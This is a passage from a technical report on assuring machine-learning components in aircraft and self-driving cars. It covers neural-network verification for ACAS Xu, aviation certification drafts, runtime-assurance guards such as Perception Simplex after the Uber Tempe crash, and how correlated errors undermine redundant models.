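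Damour and colleagues recognised part of this problem. Their full safety case, which has 120 elements, includes the defeater that agreement with the standard table may not be enough. They answered it by simulating whole encounters to compare the hybrid system with the original table, and they planned to add closed-loop analysis.

A newer method, from Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer's *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), combines the two kinds of proof. The first step is to prove, from equations describing the physics, that any controller that stays within a certain set of actions will remain safe for an unlimited time. A solver then has to show only that the network never leaves this set. The result still depends on how well the equations describe the aircraft and what the intruder can do.

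### When the proof and the program use different numbers

Many solvers reason about exact real numbers, while the aircraft's computer rounds every result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. If the program then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0 instead of 1.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate a proof in practice. For a trained network, they found inputs that violated properties an exact solver had supposedly proved. They also designed networks that led a faster, approximate solver to a wrong conclusion. Because they deliberately looked for failures, their results do not show how often a wrong proof would occur by accident.

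Rounding errors cannot change the network's answer if the lead is large enough. In the worked example, an error of one millionth cannot change the answer when the lead is 0.26, but it could if the lead were only half a millionth. A developer can therefore require every proof to show a minimum lead larger than the greatest possible rounding error. Pagetti's group generates C code from its networks and reports that the code's outputs match those of the original networks to about one millionth. That difference was measured on test inputs, so a safety case would also need a calculated upper limit on the error.

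The safety case also has to show that the network used in the proof is the one on the aircraft. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the method SMIRK's team followed, uses ACAS Xu as an example of formal verification and requires developers to demonstrate that the formal model is valid. If they compress the weights from 32 to 8 bits after the proof, the solver has to check the compressed network too.

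### The state of the aviation rules

The rules for accepting this kind of evidence are still largely in draft. The EU implements the AI Act's high-risk requirements for aircraft through aviation law. To do this, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a general framework of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

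EASA's technical guidance is in its AI concept paper. Issue 2 is dated March 2024, and Proposed Issue 03 is dated June 3, 2026 (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, and had a ten-week consultation. It is the last concept paper in EASA's current plan.

Christensen and colleagues compared the hybrid design with the objectives in Issue 2. Objective LM-10 requires developers to verify the trained model against its requirements. If every table point is a requirement, running the network on every point completes this verification. Objective LM-04 requires a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. For large networks, statistical methods give limits too loose to be useful. In the hybrid design, the difference is zero because no table point remains untested.

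Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into a limit derived in advance and a check of the finished model. Christensen and colleagues claim that their method satisfies the check but acknowledge that the limits derived in advance are still too loose. Their claim rests on their own reading of the guidance, not a decision by EASA, and applies only to the table points.

The industry's own standard for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that contain machine learning will be ED-324, which the American body SAE publishes as ARP6983. EUROCAE, the European standards body, invited comments on a draft in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working-group page listed a target of December 31, 2026. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming.

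*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, a follow-up to the 2021 study, provides reusable arguments for ACAS Xu based on the draft standard, so developers can already practise with it. The paper warns that some of these arguments may need to change when the final standard appears.

### Why a camera has no such table

The method could work for other systems that already rely on tables, such as some engine controls. It does not work for camera images, because even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions, far too many to store or check one by one.

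Even unlimited memory would not solve the problem, because no calculation can determine which of those images contain a pedestrian. The ACAS Xu table is calculated from a model of how aircraft move. For images, people label a sample instead, and a network can match every label yet fail on a new image. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accordingly lists specifiability, the ability to state fully what a system should do, among seven main challenges for certification.

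A solver can still certify the answer for a box of small changes around one labelled image, but moving the pedestrian one step to the left or adding a sticker produces an image outside that box. Neighbouring boxes cover the whole operating domain of ACAS Xu, whereas boxes around photographs leave almost all of a vision system's domain uncovered.

Developers of camera systems therefore have to argue from their data. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), a team working with the draft ARP6983 defined the operating domain first and then designed its datasets to match. Pagetti's presentation shows that this can be difficult for a system that detects small drones. The existing images did not cover the whole domain, and they were biased in their backgrounds and in where the drones appeared. Once the team had noticed the bias in position, it corrected it by creating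 images with drones spread evenly across the frame.

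## Obstacle detection guarded by a simpler, verified monitor

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away and travelling at 72 kilometres an hour. A car braking hard can stop from that speed in less than 30 metres. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

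### From detection to impact

The software used an object's class and its earlier positions to predict where it would go. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, list how it classified Herzberg:

| Time before impact | Class | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 seconds | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 seconds | Vehicle | Lidar |
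| 3.8 to 2.7 seconds | Switching between vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 seconds | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 seconds | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 seconds | Bicycle | Lidar |

Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and started predicting her path from scratch. It tracked her until the crash but never detected that she was walking into the vehicle's lane.

About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent, then withheld braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The design also ruled out emergency braking when it could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at 7.5 metres per second squared would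 have cut the impact speed from 63 kilometres an hour to 30 or less. After the delay, the same braking could have reduced it by only about 5 kilometres an hour.

That left the human operator as the only fallback. She was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one less than five months before the crash. Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, which the NTSB concluded removed a layer of redundancy.

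After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available during automated driving and put a second operator back in the car. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Even if that is true, the revised software could misjudge another situation, so a safety case needs to show what would stop the car then.

### The Simplex architecture

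The computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in 2001. As in a design with an AI channel beside a conventional one, a switching rule transfers control from a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify to a simple, verified one. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance because the system enforces safety while it runs instead of relying on proof that the complex controller is correct.

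The rule allows an action only if the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and the simple controller can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the rule is applied every tenth of a second, the car covers two metres between decisions, so the simple controller must take over at the first decision where the gap is less than 27 metres.

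This works if the rule is given the wall's correct position. In a self-driving car, a learned detector usually supplies that information. If the detector misses a stopped lorry, a verified brake controller that uses the detector's list of objects will not brake for it.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector. The main driving software is Baidu's open-source Apollo 5.0, while the safety layer uses Depth Clustering, a conventional algorithm that finds obstacles from the shape of lidar measurements. The safety layer compares the two sets of obstacles and brakes if the main software has missed one that the car could hit within the time it needs to stop.

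To avoid a collision, the safety layer needs only the distance to each obstacle and the stretch of road the obstacle blocks, so it does not classify anything. It may underestimate a distance, which causes early braking, but an overestimate could make it brake too late. The safety argument therefore needs a fixed limit on the size of any overestimate.

### Why the lidar detector cannot miss a tall obstacle

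A typical rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle, so every direction gives a column of points. The lowest points usually lie on the road. Depth Clustering works up the column and calculates the slope between neighbouring points:

α = arctan(Δz / Δx)

Here Δz is the difference in height and Δx is the horizontal distance. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If it changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm treats the upper point and every point above it as part of an obstacle.

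In the central proof, two beams hit a vertical obstacle. The slope from the last point on the road to the lower point on the obstacle is an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees. The slope between the two points on the obstacle is 90 degrees. So the slope changes by α at the lower point and by 90 − α at the upper one. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold.

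An obstacle that only one beam hits must meet an extra condition, because its single slope has to exceed 10 degrees. Beams also spread apart with distance, so an obstacle must be taller to guarantee detection farther away. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) turns the exact results into a simpler rule with a safety margin:

height ≥ a × distance + b

The constants a and b depend on the lidar and how it is mounted. For the 64-beam lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the exact minimum height stayed below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range. No comparable rule exists for the learned detector, because nobody knows which property of a lorry makes the network recognise it.

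The proof rests on several assumptions:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Beams return from the first solid surface they hit | Smoke, rain or fog, or very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces |
| The obstacle is wide enough | A thin sheet seen edge-on; the minimum width at 75 metres is 17 centimetres |
| At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle | Objects closer than about 6.7 metres to the lidar on Waymo's car, which need additional sensors |
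| The obstacle's surface is steeper than the threshold | Something shaped like a shallow ramp |
| Measurement errors stay within a known limit | A faulty or badly calibrated lidar |

The detection rule also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The complete algorithm then groups points and filters out noise, and the proof does not show that these later steps keep every real obstacle. Bansal and colleagues leave the later steps to future work. Until someone verifies them, a safety case can claim only that the core of the detector is verified.

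### From detection distance to a speed limit

If the car can always detect an obstacle at a known distance, engineers can calculate the highest speed from which it will stop in time. Let v be the speed, L the longest delay before braking starts, a the deceleration and D the available distance. The car travels vL during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking:

D = vL + v² / (2a)

Solving for the speed gives:

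v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For a simulated car, Bansal and colleagues used a delay of 0.01 seconds, a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a safety margin of 10 centimetres. The obstacle was the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. They calculated a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second (64 kilometres an hour). At that speed the car travels 0.2 metres before braking starts and 20.9 metres while braking, for a total of 21.1 metres.

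The limit therefore implies guaranteed detection at only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. Its 32 beams are too far apart to guarantee detection of such a low object any farther away. To travel at 110 kilometres an hour, the car would need guaranteed detection at about 63 metres.

The formula also shows how much the limit depends on the conditions. The following table changes one value at a time:

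| Conditions | Highest guaranteed speed |
|---|---|
| Published values | 64 km/h |
| Longest computing time measured, 0.048 seconds | 63 km/h |
| An added one-second wait before braking, as in Uber's design | 42 km/h |
| A slippery road that allows only 4 m/s² | 47 km/h |
| Haze that cuts the lidar's range to 10 metres | 44 km/h |

The second row affects the argument more than the speed. The team measured longest computing times of 38 and 10 milliseconds for the safety layer's two parts, together almost five times the "worst-case" delay in the calculation. These times exclude the wait for the next lidar measurement. By the team's rule of thumb, dense fog cuts the lidar's range to one metre. The lowest beam meets the road 3.9 metres from the sensor, beyond that range, so no speed limit can restore the guarantee.

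The theorem covers stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away from the car, but not oncoming vehicles or people who step into the road. It assumes that the brakes work and that data reach the safety layer on time.

### What the tests add to the proof

The team tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car risked hitting. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected and marked the other 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 and found that 153 had labels that were misplaced or larger than the real object. The other 10 all showed the same vehicle, which the algorithm had split into several pieces. They concluded that the detector had missed none of the obstacles.

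That is encouraging, but the same object appears in many consecutive measurements, so there were fewer than 7,565 independent tests. The scenes also contained no fog or rain, and the system's designers judged the doubtful cases.

The braking tests used about 2,400 simulated runs towards a stopped vehicle, at starting speeds from 18 to 144 kilometres an hour and starting distances from 10 to 100 metres. In some runs, fault injection removed the vehicle from the main software's detections. Below 64 kilometres an hour, the guarded car had the same outcomes as a car that braked from the start of the run. Some of these runs still ended in a collision because they began too close to the vehicle for any car to stop in time. Above 64 kilometres an hour, the guarded car collided more often than the car that braked from the start.

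The results support the calculation for the situation it describes, but they provide much less evidence about unnecessary braking. The paper shows a run past an obstacle in the next lane, starting at one metre per second. The guard caused some additional braking, but a test at walking pace cannot show how often this would happen on a busy road.

### Letting the guard use the model's output

Much of this unnecessary braking occurs because the guard has no lane information, so it may treat a parked car beside the road as if it were in the way. The learned software detects lanes, but the guard is normally not allowed to use that information, because a mistake by the model could then disable the component meant to catch it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) cites the automotive standard ISO 26262 and the aviation software standard DO-178C as the basis for this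 prohibition.

The paper argues for a limited exception. Its method represents the driving software as a network of functions, with an arrow wherever one function depends on another. The guard may use a function's output only if no path of arrows connects that function to the obstacle detector in either direction. It may not use a function that feeds the detector, because a fault there could make both miss the same obstacle. The paper also excludes functions that use the detector's results, because their output would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

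Lane detection passes this test. When the guard finds an obstacle that the obstacle detector missed, it brakes as before if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator if it is in a neighbouring lane, and ignores it if it is farther to the side.

If lane detection is correct, this change preserves the original guarantee. If it is wrong at the same time as obstacle detection, the guard may ignore something in the car's path. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault alone leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the chance that an unguarded obstacle fault does, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the guard. With both faults present, and taking invented values of 20, 90 and 50 per cent, the chance of unsafe driving is:

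| Architecture | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 92% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 56% |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that depends on f₂ and f₃, which they do not measure. They also compare correct lane detection to working brakes, since a car needs both anyway. The comparison is weak because engineers can verify a brake system by conventional means, whereas the lane detector is another learned function. In the experiment, both outputs came from the same end-to-end network and the same sensor data. Even with no arrow between them in the diagram, darkness or a dirty sensor could still degrade both.

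When the model proposes an unsafe action, the guard can also send the obstacle's location back to the model and request a new plan. The guard checks the new plan too, and takes over if it is still unsafe.

The team tested the use of lane information in the driving simulator CARLA, with ten runs for each design and scenario:

| Scenario and design | Collisions | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane, no guard | 10 of 10 runs | 0 |
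| Obstacle in the car's lane, either guard | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle near the lane, no guard | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Obstacle near the lane, Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| Obstacle near the lane, with lane information | 0 | 7 of 10 |

The guard still protected the car and made far fewer needless stops. However, seven completed runs out of ten are consistent with a true completion rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The simulator also ended a run whenever emergency braking brought the car to a full stop, so the experiment does not show whether the car could have continued safely.

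The researchers tested the requests for a new plan in a separate simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes before it needed emergency braking. They have not yet tested both additions in one system. All the obstacles stood still, and the CARLA roads had no other traffic.

### Guards in commercial cars

Automatic emergency braking, the function that Uber switched off, is the most common commercial guard. It uses a simpler view of the road than a self-driving system, although some versions also use learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current versions helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at junctions.

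Other industrial guards check the car's planned movements. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and NVIDIA's Safety Force Field calculate whether a manoeuvre would leave enough room to avoid a collision. Engineers can verify these calculations, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the proposed designs use the same picture of the surroundings as the main software. If the main perception system misses a pedestrian, the safety calculation omits the pedestrian too.

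Waymo has described an onboard validation layer that checks the output of its learned driving model, and NVIDIA has described a conventional driving stack that runs in parallel with its learned one. Neither company appears to have published enough detail for an outsider to assess these guards as one can assess Perception Simplex. An assessor would need to know whether each guard has its own perception, which obstacles it is certain to detect, how quickly it acts, how often it overrides the model, and how many of those overrides are false alarms.

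### How much credit to give the model

Bloomfield and Rushby take what they call the dependability perspective, which means trusting learned components as little as possible and relying on simpler ones to guard them. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which means seeking assurance in the model itself through careful training, testing and analysis. SMIRK's safety case mostly follows the trustworthiness perspective, since it relies on test results for the trained detector.

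Their main argument is that testing alone would take too long. If a system has run for n hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, there is only about an even chance that it will run for another n hours without one. Testing to a target of one failure in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years. Even for a target of one in ten million hours, 1,000 cars would have to drive day and night for about 14 months without failure, and a significant change to the model could invalidate the result.

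Knowledge of the design can reduce this burden. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10n failure-free hours. They can gain such confidence in a small conventional program by examining its requirements and code. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for a neural network because its workings are too opaque.

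They compare several ways of arranging the components. Four of them show what difference the guard's source of information makes:

| Arrangement | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and driving, no guard | No assurance |
| A verified check on the car's actions, using the learned system's picture of the road | The calculation can be verified, but the picture may be wrong |
| A conventional backup with its own view of the road | Strong assurance is possible if the backup covers the hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
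| The same backup, plus several different learned perception systems and a check on actions | The backup still provides the assurance but has to intervene less often |

The last arrangement resembles the protection of a nuclear power station. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system takes over if the others fail. The limitation system's job is to make emergency shutdowns rare, so it does not have to be perfect.

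Evidence about the model still matters in a safety case that relies on guards. If the model misses an obstacle once an hour, a perfect guard will brake hard once an hour, which neither passengers nor following drivers will accept. If the model misses one every 10,000 hours, the same guard may be tolerable. Test results can support a claim of one miss in 10,000 hours far more easily than one in a billion hours. A second learned system adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

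Bloomfield and Rushby accept that developers need both perspectives, because a guard without learned perception cannot recognise many hazards on the road. The disagreement is over how much of the safety claim may rest on the model. For detecting a stopped car in clear air, when the vehicle is travelling below the calculated speed, the argument for relying on the guard is stronger, because its limits follow from the geometry of the beams, whereas a test score describes only a sample of situations.

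### When a simple guard brakes too often or too late

Other situations are less favourable:

| Situation | Lidar guard | What the model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cardboard box in the lane | May brake hard for a harmless object | Recognise that the car can drive over it |
| Person about to step off the kerb | No guarantee | Predict the movement and slow down early |
| Red light at an empty junction | No obstacle to detect | Recognise the signal |
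| Deer jumps out while a lorry follows closely | Brakes if the model has missed the deer | Choose the least dangerous response |

The safety case can address the red light only with evidence about the model, so giving the model no credit would leave that hazard without an argument. The available evidence may still be too weak, in which case the developer may have to restrict the car's operating domain, for instance to a separate track with no traffic lights or pedestrians.

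False alarms are a problem even in a restricted domain. A lidar guard that makes ten decisions a second and brakes needlessly once in a million decisions would do so about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven ten hours a day, this would happen about 360 times a day.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, and altered what the car perceived in 9,661 of them. Missed vehicles and phantom objects both raised the odds of a collision. Braking for a phantom object can leave a car in the path of crossing traffic. The rule that an obstacle detector can safely report obstacles as nearer than they are therefore holds only for collisions with those obstacles.

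The guard could wait for confirmation before it brakes. With the values from Perception Simplex, waiting an extra tenth of a second (Uber's delay was one second) would lower the guaranteed speed from 64 to 61 kilometres an hour. That reduction would be reasonable if the wait removed most false alarms.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as dense traffic or motorway driving. A traffic guard could use radar and emergency braking, while a motorway guard could sense farther ahead and reduce speed gently. This should cut both false alarms and harsh interventions, but the car must select the right guard. If that selection requires learned perception, the safety case again depends on a learned model.

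To limit false alarms, Perception Simplex intervenes only when the main software has failed to detect an obstacle. It releases the brakes once the software detects the obstacle, even if a collision would follow. The main software, which is more capable, decides how to respond to obstacles it has detected. In Tempe, however, Uber's software had detected Herzberg and was still tracking her at the moment of impact. If her position in its list of objects was accurate, Perception Simplex would not have braked, because it would have found no missed obstacle.

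A guard that braked for any solid object in the car's path, whether or not the model had detected it, would have had a better chance of slowing the car. It would also brake more often for harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes. To justify this design, a developer would need to know how often the guard brakes unnecessarily in ordinary traffic, and neither of the Simplex papers measures this on real roads.

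## Redundant channels and whether their errors coincide

The lidar guard in Perception Simplex can stop a car but cannot drive it. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance chips and self-driving systems, has developed two perception subsystems that can each support driving on its own. One uses only cameras, and the other only radar and lidar. Mobileye argues that the two will rarely miss the same dangerous object, and that each therefore needs far less testing than a single combined system. How often they fail together cannot be calculated from their separate error rates.

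### Multiplying failure rates

Many developers combine camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the surroundings. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), a paper from Mobileye's parent company Intel, objects that mud on a camera lens could then spoil the whole picture. Mobileye therefore builds two pictures. According to its *True Redundancy*, Mobileye built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The production car combines both subsystems, with the camera subsystem as its backbone.

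Mobileye calculates the chance of missing a critical object by multiplying the chances for the two subsystems:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar and lidar miss)

Weast's target is one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours, which no fleet could realistically demonstrate by driving. He instead requires each of two subsystems to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours, and multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours. He estimates that 100 cars could prove the 10,000-hour rate in a few months. This is plausible, since 30,000 hours without a failure, or 300 hours per car, are enough for 95 per cent confidence. Mobileye (2018) described the saving as the difference between a billion hours and the square root of a billion, about 32,000.

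The result depends on the unit of time, when it should depend on how long each failure lasts. If we multiply failure rates per minute instead of per hour and convert back, we get six billion hours instead of 100 million. Multiplying hourly rates treats two failures in the same hour as simultaneous, which is cautious if a miss lasts one second but not if mud covers a lens all day.

Independence is a bigger problem. Let λ be the hourly failure rate of each subsystem and β the share of its failures that affect both at once. The joint rate is then roughly:

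βλ + λ²

With λ at one in 10,000 hours, this gives:

| Share of failures common to both | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 million hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 million hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million hours |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 hours |

The car misses Weast's target if even 0.1 per cent of failures are shared by both channels. At 10 per cent, it is only twice as good as a human driver, who by Weast's figure causes an injury crash about once in 50,000 hours. For duplicated hardware, engineers often assume that 1 to 10 per cent of failures are shared.

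### Primary, guardian and fallback

The multiplication applies to missed objects, and only if the car responds when either subsystem reports an object. The car then also brakes for a false alarm from either subsystem, so false alarms roughly double. With three sensors they triple, according to *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, Driving Vision News' summary of a 2025 talk.

A majority vote among three sensors limits both kinds of error, but it needs a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake. Three systems may place the edge of a lane in three different positions, leaving no majority. Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and its technology chief, Shalev-Shwartz, proposed a different rule for such cases in their 2024 presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. A primary system proposes where the lane runs, and a guardian checks whether the proposal is valid.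 If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the proposal of a third system, the fallback.

The combined system can fail in three ways:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its proposal.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its proposal, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its proposal and the fallback is wrong.

Each way requires at least two failures. If each system fails independently with probability ε, the total is:

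3ε² − 2ε³

This failure rate is the same as for a majority vote. If ε is one in 1,000, the combined system fails about three times in a million. Mobileye explains that, for a decision to brake, the camera, radar and lidar can take the three roles, and the result then always matches the majority.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also argue for training the systems separately. In their mathematical model, three sensors have independent errors, and one sensor is much harder to learn from than the other two. A network trained on all three at once stays at an error of about ε for a long time because it relies on the easy sensors. Separate training followed by a vote reaches an error of the order of ε². The model assumes independence, so it cannot show whether real sensors fail independently.

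### The design in 2026

TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* still describes independent sensing systems that work in parallel and check each other. The main vehicle for the technology is Volkswagen's electric van, the ID. Buzz AD. Volkswagen started pre-series production in March 2026 and plans to build about 500 vans that year and begin series production in 2027, according to *VW Nutzfahrzeuge fährt Vorserienproduktion des autonomen ID. Buzz AD hoch* (2026).

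The vans carry passengers in trials. Motor1's *Volkswagen trasforma l'ID. Buzz in un robotaxi modulare con 26 sensori* describes tests with preselected users in Hamburg. In Florida, a human operator is on board to take over, according to Buzzarena's *Face à des ventes qui s'écroulent, Volkswagen change de stratégie*. Mobileye plans its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027, starting with 100 cars, according to press reports quoted in Off the Kuff's *Here comes Mobileye*.

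Mobileye does not appear to have published how often its two subsystems fail together. It no longer treats the failure rate as sufficient. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also requires the developer to eliminate unreasonable risks and to disclose which risks it considers unreasonable.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers argued about independence long before they used neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and a voter compares their outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs and compared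 its answers with those of a reference program.

Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have coincided on about 130. Eight versions failed together on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

Voting still helped. The failure counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, one-nineteenth the failure rate of the average single version. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

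Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues objected that the experiment had not followed the method properly. They said the task was too small, the development process was not disciplined enough, and their own projects had produced few shared errors. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. A stricter process may well reduce shared errors, but a developer who multiplies the versions' failure rates together needs almost no shared errors and has to measure how many remain.

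### How a few shared errors dominate a vote

Suppose three models are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, and that any two wrong models outvote the third. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Now suppose that a fifth of each model's errors are shared by all three. These shared errors occur 0.2 per cent of the time, and voting cannot correct them. The remaining errors coincide by chance about 0.02 per cent of the time, so the majority is wrong about 0.22 per cent of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors by a factor of 4.6 instead of 34. Adding six more models with the same shared errors would remove most of the chance coincidences but none of the shared errors.

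Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that errors can coincide more often than independence predicts because some inputs are harder than others, even if the models do not copy each other. Suppose 2 per cent of images are hard, and each model independently gets half of the hard images wrong and none of the easy ones. Each model is then wrong on 1 per cent of all images. Two models are both wrong on a quarter of the hard images, or 0.5 per cent of the total, which is 50 times as often as independence predicts. A majority vote among three models is wrong on half of the hard images, so it does no better than a single model.

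In general, let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen model fails on a given input, and p the average of θ over all inputs. Then:

P(two models both fail) = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for road scenes.

### Measurements on learned models

In 2019 Fumio Machida extended N-version programming to machine learning, considering systems that run different models, give one model different versions of the input, or do both. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk found in 2021 that image models' errors overlap less when their training methods differ more. They combined two models that each classified about 76.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly and reached 83.4 per cent, a useful gain that still removed less than a third of the errors.

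Researchers have since used multiple-choice tests, which record the wrong answers each model picks, to measure shared errors in language models on a larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, every pair of models agreed more often than the 12.7 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so a developer who replaces both channels with better models may gain less than the models' separate scores suggest.

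*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models answered the same 160 of more than 12,000 test questions incorrectly. Even if each model had been wrong 70 per cent of the time, independent errors would give only about a 1 in 45 chance of any such question occurring in the whole test. On one of the 160 questions, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer from nine wrong options. The answer key may be wrong for some of these questions, in which case the models were right.

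A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the votes alone did not show which one. Models that were wrong on the same question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The vote also gave weak models as much weight as strong ones, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model.

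*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a more careful count of joint failures. Each model answers a question several times, and the researchers pair every answer of one model with every answer of the other. Suppose one model is wrong in three of five attempts and the other in two of five. Of the 25 pairs, six contain two correct answers and are excluded. If all the wrong answers are the same, six of the remaining 19 pairs (32 per cent) are joint failures. The researchers then estimate how much of the agreement comes from wrong options that most models tend to choose. This correction helps identify the cause, but a safety case needs the uncorrected number of joint failures, because a shared error does the same harm whatever caused it.

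These results come from language models answering exam questions, a very different case from a camera and a lidar watching a road. They apply more directly to a developer who trains two networks on similar data from the same sensor and expects their errors to be independent.

### What different sensors, data and methods buy

Errors can coincide because models share training data, labels or a design, or because the input is hard for all of them. Each kind of diversity removes some of these causes:

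| What differs | Shared errors it can reduce | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Network design or training method | Mistakes that come from one way of learning | Gaps in the data, wrong labels |
| Training images | Objects that one dataset lacks | Objects that are rare everywhere, shared labelling rules |
| People who label the images | Individual labelling mistakes | Ambiguous instructions |
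| Sensors | Glare, darkness, reflections | Objects hidden from every sensor, heavy rain, a shared mounting |

Changing a model's design does little to prevent shared errors if most of the learned weights stay the same. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a model that handles images and the text-only model it was based on gave the same answer in 97 per cent of the cases where both were wrong.

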